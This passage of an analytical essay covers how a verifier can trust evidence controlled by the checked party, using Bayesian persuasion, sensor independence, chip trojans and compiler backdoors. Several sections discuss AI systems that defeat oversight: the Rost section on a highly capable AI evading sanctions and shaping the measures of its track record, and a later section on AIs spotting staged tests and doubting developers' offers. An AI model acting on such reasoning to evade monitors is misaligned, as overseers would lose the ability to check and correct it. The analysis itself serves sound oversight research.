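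Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts with no justification for a claim and knows in advance that the inquiry won't count against it, yet would gain justification if the claim were true. He thinks no sound theory of justification should permit this. The king is like an official who reads a log that the counterparty would have kept clean no matter what left the plant. The likelihood ratio for such a log is 1.

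Some philosophers accept bootstrapping because they think the alternative is scepticism. William Alston granted that if sense perception is reliable, people can use its track record to show that it is. He added that the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. Likewise, if the log is accurate, the official could use it to show that it is, but the official wouldn't know whether it was accurate to begin with.

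Checking a source against itself can reveal accidental faults. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if people's eyesight went wrong at random, they would notice that many of their beliefs were inconsistent. A scanner with a loose wire would also produce inconsistent readings, such as a drone that appears smaller on a second pass. A consistent log is therefore some evidence against accidental faults, but much weaker evidence against falsification, because whoever falsifies the log can make it consistent.

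Roxanne could find out whether her gauge is reliable by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum notes that philosophers often call for such an "independent" check without explaining what makes it independent. He tentatively suggests that it is partly the investigator's ability to notice a bad result. A second gauge might not qualify. Melchior considers someone who checks one thermometer against another. This seems to test the first, but it leaves open whether the pair is reliable, and using their readings to answer that question would be bootstrapping again. Adding a third thermometer would leave the same problem.

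### Ten sensors and one common cause

Extra sources can still add a great deal of evidence if they fail separately. Suppose that *n* sensors watch the drone plant, and that each one, when it is working properly, detects a violation with probability *d*. Let *c* be the chance that a counterparty in breach has captured all of them together, in which case every sensor shows "all clear". If it hasn't, each sensor misses the violation with probability 1 − *d*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The chance of a unanimous "all clear" during a violation is therefore

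*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

Suppose also that a complying plant always gets an "all clear" from every sensor. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by this expression. If each sensor catches half of all violations, so that *d* is 0.5, the ratios are:

| Number of sensors | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 19.6 |
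| 20 | about 1 million | 100 | 20.0 |

With ten sensors and no chance of joint capture, a unanimous "all clear" would raise the official's confidence from 75 per cent to 99.97 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of joint capture (*c*) cuts the likelihood ratio from 1,024 to about 20, and the official's final confidence to 98.3 per cent. Adding sensors hardly helps, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, or 20. Doubling the number of sensors to twenty raises the ratio by less than 0.5. Halving *c* with the original ten nearly doubles it, to about 39.

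*c* is the chance of capture *given that the counterparty is cheating*. It can be high even if whole networks seldom fail, because a counterparty can choose when to cheat. If it would break the agreement only after capturing every sensor, *c* is 1, and a unanimous "all clear" is worthless however many sensors there are.

The same limit applies when cryptographers test whether large numbers are prime. In a standard test, each round catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so 64 rounds should let one through with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, point out that all the rounds run on the same computer. A stray cosmic ray could flip one bit in the program and make it accept every number. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the test's theoretical error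 rate, and extra rounds do not reduce it. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors does reduce it, lowering the equivalent of *c*.

### When unanimity is a bad sign

More agreement among sources can reduce confidence, not just stop adding to it. Gunn and colleagues consider a police identity parade in which many witnesses pick out the same suspect. They draw on an experiment in which people who had watched a staged crime picked out the culprit 52 per cent of the time when he was in the line-up. They estimate that each witness has a 13 per cent chance of picking out an innocent suspect. They also suppose that one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at such a parade choose him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty.

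The court starts with a 50 per cent probability of guilt. On these figures, three witnesses who agree raise it to about 94 per cent, its peak. A fourth lowers it to 92 per cent, and by the tenth it is down to about 59. Ten witnesses at a fair parade would all pick out a guilty man only about once in 700 times, but ten at a biased parade would all pick the suspect about once in three. As more witnesses agree, bias goes from an unlikely explanation to the likely one. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses in agreement are weaker evidence than three.

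Gunn and colleagues find an old precedent in the Talmud, which acquits a defendant if the Sanhedrin unanimously finds him guilty. This court used 23 judges for most capital crimes. The Talmud gives a different reason for acquittal, which is that the court must wait until the next day in the hope of finding points in the defendant's favour. The numbers in the parade example also depend on assumptions. The 90 per cent is a guess, and the model treats every parade as either fair or badly biased, although real bias comes in degrees.

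Confidence falls in this example because honest witnesses often disagree. In the table above it only levels off, because a complying plant never triggers an alarm, so unanimity is expected. Real scanners do give false alarms. Suppose each working scanner gives one 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of joint capture is 5 per cent whether or not the plant complies. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous "all clear" then peaks at about 12.7 with eight scanners. With fifty it is only 2.5, because fifty working scanners would probably give at least one false alarm, so a unanimous "all clear" suggests capture.

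A verifier can use this to catch a careless deceiver. But a counterparty that knew how often the scanners gave false alarms could add the right number of them to its reports, which would then no longer look suspiciously perfect.

### Checks that fail together

Institutions also rely on several checks at once. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that these checks stay separate only while the overseers are roughly as capable as the party they oversee. His main example is a central bank. It publishes minutes, its governors testify before the legislature, and politicians can replace them. If the minutes are obscure, the testimony and the power to replace governors still work, because legislators have their own economists and can see whether inflation is on target.

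Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited public role such as verifying compliance with a treaty. People may be unable to follow its published reasoning. When it testifies, the committee can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. The overseers may see the outcomes but lack the analytical tools to work out whether the system caused them. They could threaten to remove the system, but the threat won't work if the system can evade the sanction. The three checks fail together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance for themselves. Rost adds that such a system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge its track record.

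A wide gap in ability raises *c* in the formula, and adding another committee doesn't lower *c* if its members face the same gap. Similarly, ten scanners from ten makers amount to little more than one source if the official can't read any of the images without the counterparty's help.

Rost's argument is conceptual and has no measurements. It is also partly true by definition, since he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to stop the overseers from evaluating the system independently. So it doesn't show how wide the gap has to be before the checks fail, or whether they fail suddenly or one at a time. The argument seems weakest to me when extended to sanctions, because cutting off a machine's power doesn't require understanding its reasons, although knowing when to do it might.

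Rost also suggests that several such systems with different aims might check one another. The benefit would depend on how often the systems make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

### What would make two sources independent

Two honest scanners at the same gate will usually agree, because the same drones pass both of them. They are still independent for verification if, when the counterparty is in breach, a false "all clear" from one doesn't make a false "all clear" from the other more likely. The official can learn little about this from the number of scanners, because independence depends on what the scanners have in common.

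If one company made both scanners, a single hidden instruction could blind both. Using different makers removes that risk unless both buy the same chip or install updates from the same server, so the official has to look further up the supply chain. Whoever operates the scanners can recalibrate them or switch them off, regardless of who made them. If both scanners send their readings over one communication line, the counterparty can alter both sets of data there. Even without tampering, two AI systems from rival companies could both mistake a folded wing for a roof beam when labeling the images, because they learned from the same pictures.

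It also helps if the sources measure different things. A cover that disguises a wing's shape from a camera doesn't change the wing's weight on the road scales. A source that the counterparty doesn't know about is harder to capture, though the counterparty may guess that it exists.

Splitting sensors into independent sets can help more than adding sensors. Suppose the ten sensors form two sets of five, and a cheating counterparty has a 5 per cent chance of capturing each set, independently of the other. The chance that all ten miss a violation is then (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5⁵)², or about 0.0064, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 157. A single set, however large, could never give a ratio above 20. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single event, such as a break-in at a shared network, captures both sets, the ratio falls to about 61.

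The counterparty's ability is also a common cause. If it has broken into one maker's systems, it is more likely to be able to break into another's, even if the two makers have never dealt with each other. Two sets of sensors that are independent against an unskilled opponent may not be against a skilled one.

The official can't estimate *c* from the sensors' own history, because joint capture could also produce a year with no sign of it. Relying on that history would repeat Roxanne's mistake on a larger scale. A better test is to send a real four-metre wing through the gate unannounced and see which sensors report it. The official would then know if any sensors missed it. But a counterparty able to recognise the test could let the sensors work properly for that night.

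## How far can a party that controls the evidence move a rational judge?

A counterparty that always sends the "all clear" can't persuade an official who knows this, because its reports have a likelihood ratio of 1. It does better if it lets some bad news through. Economists have calculated how much better, assuming the official reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the counterparty produces its evidence.

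### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. Without an investigation the judge always acquits, because the defendant is probably innocent. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction 30 per cent of the time.

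The prosecutor's best investigation leads to a conviction 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 go free, and all of them are innocent. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but she can't do better than follow its results. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

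This works because the judge would have acquitted everyone anyway, so the prosecutor loses no convictions by clearing 40 people completely, and clearing them makes the remaining 60 look guiltier.

In general, a rational judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other limit: for any spread of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it. Write *μ₀* for the judge's starting belief, *v*(*μ*) for the sender's expected payoff when she ends up with belief *μ*, and *τ*(*μ*) for the probability that she does. The sender then chooses *τ* to maximise

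Σ *τ*(*μ*) *v*(*μ*), subject to Σ *τ*(*μ*) *μ* = *μ₀*

The best payoff the sender can get is the height of the concave closure of *v* at the starting belief. The concave closure is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph of *v*, like a string pulled tight over the top of it. The sender gains from persuasion only at starting beliefs where this curve is above the graph. If *v* is concave, the two coincide and the sender can do no better than to reveal nothing, while if *v* is convex, the sender does best to reveal everything.

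### Sixty drone plants

Suppose an official, warier than the one at the gate in earlier sections, thinks it 60 per cent likely that a drone plant is keeping the agreement and will renew its licence only if at least 90 per cent sure. The counterparty wants the licence whether or not it is complying. It chooses the gate scanner's design, tells the official how it will work, and cannot change it afterwards.

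The counterparty's payoff is 0 when the official's belief is below 0.9 and 1 otherwise. The tight string therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.9. At a belief of 0.6, its height is 0.6/0.9, so with the best scanner the counterparty gets the licence two-thirds of the time.

Suppose there are 60 such plants, of which 36 comply and 24 cheat. The scanner gives the "all clear" to all 36 complying plants and to one in six of the cheats, or 4 plants. It raises the alarm at the other 20. Since 36 of the 40 plants with an "all clear" comply, the official is exactly 90 per cent sure that each one complies and renews all 40 licences, including those of the 4 cheats.

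The official gains nothing from this. Insisting on 90 per cent makes sense if licensing a cheat does nine times as much harm as licensing a complying plant does good. The 36 good licences then do 36 units of good and the 4 bad ones do 36 units of harm, so the net benefit is zero, the same as if the official had refused everyone. With a scanner that was always accurate, the net benefit would have been 36.

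The counterparty gains little from persuasion when the standard is high. It would have won 36 licences by telling the truth, and it wins 40 by persuasion. If the judge initially assigns probability *p* to compliance and requires a higher probability *t* to accept, the counterparty wins acceptance with probability *p*/*t*, and a share 1 − *t* of the acceptances are violations. An official who required only a 75 per cent probability of compliance would renew 48 licences, 12 of them for violators.

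An official would do better still if they could make a binding promise to refuse whenever they had any doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender would then have to reveal everything. The promise is hard to keep, because an official who is 95 per cent sure has good reason to break it.

A quota can have a similar effect. If the official may renew at most 36 of the 60 licences, a counterparty that would rather see them go to complying plants has no reason to waste any on cheats. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) proves that tightening such a limit never leaves the judge worse off, provided that there are only two possible states of the world and the sender would rather have a deserving case accepted than an undeserving one. With three states, such as compliance, a minor breach and a major one, a tighter limit can hurt the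 judge. The second condition may also fail, because a counterparty that breaks the agreement for profit may prefer the licences to go to the cheats.

### When the counterparty can't bind itself

All this assumes sender commitment, meaning that the counterparty fixes how it will produce the evidence before it knows the facts, and then reports the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want a major journal to consider their trial must register it before they enrol anyone. A treaty could likewise fix the design of a scanner. But a counterparty that runs the scanner, the log and the network may not be able to make such a commitment, even if it wants to.

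Suppose the counterparty can write anything it likes in the log after it learns what left the plant. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that can be sent without penalty and that nobody can check. In the model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's still conveys rough information, and conveys less as their interests diverge. But a counterparty that wants the licence in every case will send whichever message would secure it, whether or not it complied, so the official learns nothing from the log. The official still puts the chance of compliance at 60 per cent and renews no licences. The 36 complying plants lose their licences along with the 24 cheating ones, which gives a complying counterparty a strong reason to give up its ability to lie, for example by letting the official install the scanner.

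The judge does better if the counterparty can hide evidence but can't forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that hidden information then tends to come out. A seller with the best goods proves how good they are. Buyers conclude that a silent seller's goods are not the best, so the seller with the next best goods proves their quality too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by speaking. In the drone plant example, the 36 complying plants produce their proof, and the official treats silence as an admission.

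This works only if the official knows that every complying plant has proof to show. If one complying plant in five has lost its records, a silent plant still has a 23 per cent chance of being in compliance, and the official turns away about seven plants that did nothing wrong. The proof may also be hard to define, since no single genuine document shows that a large drone never left.

### Tests that nobody hears about

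A counterparty that can't forge results can still run many tests in secret and show only the good ones. Drug companies have done something like this with trials they did not have to register in advance. Even when there was a legal deadline, sponsors submitted results on time for only 40.9 per cent of 4,209 trials whose results were due in 2018 and 2019, according to a finding cited in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026).

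A judge who expects this can allow for it. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who chooses its tests in private and discloses what it likes, to a judge who doesn't know how many tests were run. The sender can still do as well as it would with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the judge has some way to punish an unexpected disclosure.

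Their main example fits the drone plants with a change of numbers. Suppose each plant can run one test, then has an even chance of being able to run another, and so on, for an average of two tests. Complying plants always pass. A plant shows the official one pass if it has one, and otherwise a failure. For a pass to leave the official exactly 90 per cent sure that the plant complies, a cheat must pass any single test only one time in 11, where one in six was enough before. If the official ignored possible hidden failures, a pass on this stricter test would make the official 94 per cent sure. Allowing for them lowers this to 90, and the official again renews 40 licences, 4 of them for cheats.

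Dai and colleagues have the sender commit publicly to one test and then run others in secret. They find that the sender can lose out if its best plan leaves the judge with an intermediate belief that further good news would improve. The drone plants avoid this problem because an official who is 90 per cent sure that a plant isn't cheating already renews its licence, and an official who is certain of cheating won't change their mind. But the problem would arise if plants at 50 per cent could get provisional licences and the counterparty's best plan left some plants with one. The counterparty would secretly run more tests at those plants in the hope of a full licence, so the official would take the absence of further good news as a bad sign. This wouldn't happen if the official knew the maximum number of tests, because the counterparty could show that many results to prove that it had hidden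 none.

### Overruled reports and faked inputs

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, consider a sender who commissions a report from a body that it can sometimes overrule. Suppose the gate scanner is truthful unless the counterparty overrules it, which always produces an "all clear". If the counterparty manages this one time in six, one cheat in six gets through, the official is 90 per cent sure, and 40 plants keep their licences. If the chance is even slightly higher, the official falls short of 90 per cent and renews none, so trust collapses suddenly rather than gradually as the counterparty's influence grows.

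A weaker institution can even help the judge. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest, and the firm thinks the economy is as likely to be good as bad. The firm can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the central bank is fully independent, the leader asks it for a vague report that leads to a large investment half the time and a small one otherwise. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can overrule the bank one time in three, a vague report would no longer bring any large investments, so she asks for one that reveals the truth. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The drone official can't benefit this way, because the official can only renew or refuse.

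An official who checks only how often each message appears can miss tampering. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can tamper freely as long as those frequencies stay the same. A sender that cares only about the judge's decisions can't profit from this. But a counterparty that makes money from illegal drones also cares which plants get licences, because a licence is worth more to a plant that is cheating. It could give the 40 "all clears" to all 24 cheats and only 16 of the complying plants. The totals would stay the same, but only 40 per cent of the plants with an "all clear" would be complying.

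An accurate test also doesn't help if the counterparty fakes its inputs. Car makers have fitted software that cuts a vehicle's emissions when it detects an emissions test. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, look for the best test against such faking. If faking costs nothing, every plant presents whatever would pass, and the official learns nothing from any test.

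If bigger lies cost more, a stricter test helps. Suppose the agreement allows wings of up to 2 metres, but the official passes only those that measure 1.8 metres or less. A plant with 1.9-metre wings would have to disguise 10 centimetres, and a plant with 2.1-metre wings would have to disguise 30. If disguising more than 20 centimetres costs more than the licence is worth, the second plant won't try. Every complying plant then passes, some by faking their measurements, and no cheat does. If disguises are cheaper, the official has to approve some cheats at random so that they have less to gain by faking. If they are very cheap, the official also has to turn away some complying plants. Detecting fakes improves the test, and is the only way to improve it if faking is free. Faking would presumably cost less as an AI counterparty became more capable, so detection would matter more.

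### Rivals and private sources

A 2017 paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica gives some support to Rost's suggestion that AI systems with different aims might check one another. It gives conditions under which adding another sender cannot reduce the information revealed. Suppose a rival gains whenever the official refuses a licence and can run its own tests. The official is exactly 90 per cent sure after an "all clear", so the rival needs to add only a little doubt to get most of the 40 licences refused. The counterparty's only safe defence is to reveal the truth, because the rival's tests can't create doubt once the official is certain.

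Competition leads the parties to reveal more only if the rival has opposite interests and its own access to the plant. Two AI systems that both wanted the licence would have no reason to reveal more than one would. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that people acting as a lone sender used a noisy signal much as the theory predicts, and receivers acted on it. Two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total.

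The official could also have a private source. A hidden camera that catches half of all cheats and never gives a false alarm would stop 2 of the 4 that used to slip through. Complying plants would then get 36 of the 38 licences, or 95 per cent, up from 90 per cent. But if the counterparty knows about the camera, it can redesign its scanner to give the "all clear" to 8 cheats. The camera catches 4 and the other 4 get licences, so the official is back at 90 per cent, no better off than with no evidence. The counterparty can cancel the camera's benefit in this way unless the camera catches more than five cheats in six, because the official can then manage without the scanner.

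The party being checked might not need to find the verifier's camera to work out what it reports. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) presents an algorithm for a sender who sees only the receiver's decisions. The sender tries signals that would lead to different beliefs and looks for the points at which the receiver's decisions change. It uses the size and position of these jumps to infer what the receiver's private source must be reporting, then chooses its signals accordingly.

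Over *T* rounds, the algorithm's total loss compared with a sender who knew the private source from the start grows at most roughly as *T*^(3/4). The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, and under this bound halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The algorithm also assumes that the sender sees the true state and knows the receiver's preferences, and its last step can take an impractically long time to compute. Its most important assumption is that the private source never changes, so an official has good reason to move or replace the camera from time to time.

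### When the judge is wrong about the method

In these examples, the counterparty can win at most 40 of the 60 licences on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as it would under any other form of communication, so two-thirds is a ceiling. The ceiling follows from the averaging rule, which protects only an official who knows how the evidence is produced.

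Suppose the official thinks the scanner passes one cheat in six, when in fact it passes them all. The official sees 60 "all clears", is 90 per cent sure each time that the holder is honest, and renews 60 licences, 24 of them for cheats. A second "all clear" from what the official takes to be a separate scanner of the same kind would raise that confidence to 98 per cent. The counterparty could bring the official as close to certainty as it liked by adding more scanners.

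Smaller mistakes also lead to bad decisions. If the official doesn't suspect secret tests, a plant can take the one-in-six test ten times and show only one pass. A cheating plant would get at least one pass 84 per cent of the time, so the official would license about 20 of the 24. An official who is unsure how the evidence was produced should allow for that doubt, as in the case of the overruled scanner, where the official could tolerate at most a one-in-six chance of tampering.

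The official has no obvious source for an accurate figure for that chance. People usually learn how an instrument works from whoever built it or runs it. If the counterparty built or runs the scanner, its description of the scanner is one more report from the party being checked.

The averaging rule provides a crude check. An official who starts out 60 per cent confident about each of many plants should expect to average about 60 per cent after seeing the evidence. If the average is 90 per cent, either the starting figure was too low or the evidence isn't what it seems. But a counterparty that sends the right number of alarms about the wrong plants would pass this check.

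In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist who pays for research to sway a politician, the lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. To explain this, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in their example.

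### When humans control what the AI sees

Today the party in the official's position is usually an AI system. Its developers choose its training data, write many of its instructions, and can erase its memory or rerun a conversation. They also constantly test it in made-up situations. Some researchers want to offer AI systems deals, such as payment for admitting that their goals differ from their developers'. An AI has good reason to doubt such an offer. If developers stage 99 offers for every real one and the AI can't tell them apart, it should give each a 1 per cent chance of being real.

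There is an argument that a developer should always fake the offer. Suppose a company could promise an AI shares in the business if a panel of judges decides in ten years that the AI did its work as instructed. The company could fake this offer with forged contracts and invented records of past promises kept. If the AI can't tell the difference, it will behave the same way and the company will keep the shares. The fake costs less, so a company that wants the behaviour at the lowest price should never make the real offer.

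The argument undermines itself, because an AI able to follow it would conclude that every offer was fake and act as if nobody had made one. The company would then gain nothing from any offer, real or fake. Cheap talk has the same problem, which would affect even a company that fully intended to pay.

Defenders of honest deals reply that the AI can often tell a real offer from a forged one. A forger who has never drawn up a real share agreement may not know which terms would look wrong, and models have recognised staged tests from slight oddities in wording. The AI could also ask for evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as negotiations through an outsider whose writing style it knows from training. A convincing forgery might cost more than the shares, especially if an AI that saw through it secretly did its work badly. Other AI systems may also find out later how the company behaved, and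 a company that hopes to make many deals could lose more by cheating than it would save on one. Some defenders add a moral reason for honest deals, that AI systems may have interests that count.

These replies are strongest for a company that expects to deal with AI systems for years and can't control everything they learn, and weaker for a single offer to an AI that will only ever see what the company chooses. Developers also learn a great deal about safety from staged situations, so few people would want them to give up deception altogether.

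One proposal is therefore to rule out deception only about deals, and to avoid tests that closely resemble deals. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set a partial precedent when he offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment. He kept the main promises, but his prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models.

Another proposal is for a company to choose a special phrase, teach it to its models, and never lie to them when the phrase is present. The company would block the phrase in messages from ordinary users. Developers could still stage whatever they liked when the phrase was absent. But the AI would have to trust the company's filter, and some employees could probably bypass it. A digital signature doesn't obviously solve the problem, because a model would probably need outside software to check it, and the company could tamper with that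 software too.

A company could also promise to compensate any AI that later turned out to have helped it to the AI's own detriment, including one that acted on a false offer. An AI that believed this promise would risk less by taking offers at face value. It might have some reason to believe the promise if the company made it publicly, because people would argue about it online and those arguments would end up in the training data of later models. The company would find it hard to forge years of discussion among strangers, but it would still decide how much of that discussion its models read.

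## Can a measuring instrument be trusted if the other side built it?

An official who opens the gate scanner to check the counterparty's description of it will find chips with millions of parts, all too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Some of those parts might belong to a hardware trojan, a hidden change made to a chip during design or manufacture. A trojan might shut the chip down on command, leak secrets or make the scanner record a four-metre wing as two metres long. Ordinary testing can easily miss it, because the chip may work perfectly until a particular signal sets the trojan off. A software update can't remove the trojan.

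Most companies that design chips send the design to a factory, called a foundry, and receive finished chips. In principle, they can compare the chip with the design to find a trojan that the foundry added.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes to a chip can be found by comparing images of it with its design. The study used chips from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller parts, and today's most advanced chips are several generations beyond 28 nm. The researchers couldn't alter chips they already had, so a "red team" altered the designs instead, making each chip appear to have four extra logic cells (the small building blocks that carry out its operations) and six cells of the wrong kind. A "blue team", which didn't know where to look, stripped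 the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

| Generation | Cells compared | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

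The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The team hoped that a clean room and a better microscope would help. Imaging each chip took between 23 and 53 hours for an area of about one or two square millimetres, while a large AI chip covers several hundred.

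All three changes that inspection missed were replaced cells on the newest chip. Six cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but if inspection catches half of such changes, a clean result is only twice as likely for an unaltered chip as for an altered one.

It was unclear whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the chips themselves. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a better comparison method, which missed none of the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms in three of the four generations. But they also found that every generation has cells with different functions that look the same, or nearly the same, in these images. The 28 nm generation was the worst, with five pairs that their method couldn't tell apart. The red team had chosen its changes at random, and a foundry that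 chose carefully could be much harder to catch. Dorschel and colleagues showed, in two processor designs that they did not manufacture, that swapping two or three cells was enough to disable the protection of privileged operations.

More expensive kinds of microscopy might distinguish some of the look-alike cells. A cheaper defence is to work out which cells look alike and leave them out of the design.

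That defence requires the customer to control the design. Both teams assumed an honest design and an attacker who only added or swapped ordinary cells. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. If the counterparty both designed and made the scanner's chips, any trojan could be in the design too, and a perfect match between chip and design would prove only that the foundry had followed instructions. The inspection also destroys the chip, so the official can never inspect the one that will be used at the gate.

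### Buying from someone you trust

A government can control who makes its chips instead of inspecting them. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) recounts that the US Department of Defense set up its Trusted Foundry Program in 2004, a year after Deputy Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for secure access to chips for weapons and intelligence. The department paid IBM to make advanced chips in a plant with vetted staff and procedures. By August 2014 it had accredited 64 trusted suppliers, but IBM was still the only one with leading-edge technology that met its needs. IBM then transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, blamed the department for relying on one supplier after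 its advisers had warned it to look for alternatives.

The programme also fell behind commercial technology. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) gave its limit as 32 nm, while the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) put it at 90 nm for about the same period. Either limit would have ruled out a competitive AI chip. GlobalFoundries won accreditation for a 12 nm process in March 2023, and the department had no plan at that time to accredit anything more advanced.

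A panel of 27 experts led by the US Air Force's chief scientist, Coleman (2023), concluded in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* that a trusted foundry mainly keeps classified designs secret. It is reasonable to assume that staff with security clearances haven't sabotaged the chips, but impossible to prove it. The Department of Defense has been developing an alternative that looks for signs of tampering in the foundry's own production data, such as an unexplained delay to one batch. This would give the customer more evidence, but it works only if foundries are willing to hand over the data, and the data would come from the party under suspicion. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that work on the standards for this change had missed a January 2021 deadline.

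Coleman's panel also thought governments had been worrying about the wrong stage of an advanced chip's life. It rated making the silicon as the least vulnerable stage, because an outsider would find it extremely hard to alter anything there unnoticed. It considered design, testing, packaging and configuration riskier, and thought they had received less attention. This is a fair objection to studies that concentrate on the foundry, but it doesn't apply when the counterparty owns the foundry, because nobody there needs to hide anything from the management.

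In July 2026 Intel announced that it had completed a defence programme to prototype chips on 18A, its leading-edge process, and that secure volume production would follow. That could solve the problem of outdated technology, but assurance against sabotage would still depend largely on trusting the company and its staff.

Customers can also be wrong about whom they are trusting. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments over several decades, partly because it appeared neutral. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The CIA and the US National Security Agency oversaw hiring, helped design the machines, weakened their algorithms and chose sales targets, the Daily Herald reported. American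 and West German intelligence could then read the customers' secret messages. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) describes how South American dictatorships used the machines while hunting down opponents in one another's countries, without realising who owned the manufacturer.

A customer could not have learned whether a machine's cipher was strong by encrypting and decrypting messages, because a weak cipher does both just as well. The company would have had the same Swiss address whoever owned it, so the address was no evidence that its machines could be trusted. Its 120 government customers could not be counted as independent endorsements either.

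From the autumn of 1993, Swiss intelligence, which was outside the operation, had reliable information that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak cipher machines, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. The Swiss service didn't warn the customers. It used the knowledge to read foreign messages itself and failed to tell its minister, according to an English account, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Similarly, if an official buys a scanner from a neutral third party, others who discover a flaw in it may choose to exploit it rather than warn the official.

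### When the source code is clean and the program isn't

Even if nobody has tampered with a scanner's chips, the scanner runs software. The official could ask to read its source code, which is the version that programmers write. But the chips run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A programmer could rig a compiler to add a back door whenever it translated a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords, and to add the same rigging whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. The programmer could then delete all trace of these changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, but the compiler would still add the back door. Thompson concluded,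 "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Compiling the compiler again doesn't help if the only tool for the job is the compiler itself. Roxanne had the same trouble with her fuel gauge. David A. Wheeler's answer, published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 doctoral thesis, was to bring in a different compiler. He called the method diverse double-compiling, and it has two steps:

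1. Use an unrelated compiler, B, to translate the source code of the suspect compiler, A. The resulting program should behave exactly as A's source says, although its machine code will differ from A's because B translates in its own way.
2. Use that program to translate A's source code again. If A is honest, A and the new program follow the same instructions, so they should turn the same source into the same machine code. The result should therefore match the original A bit for bit.

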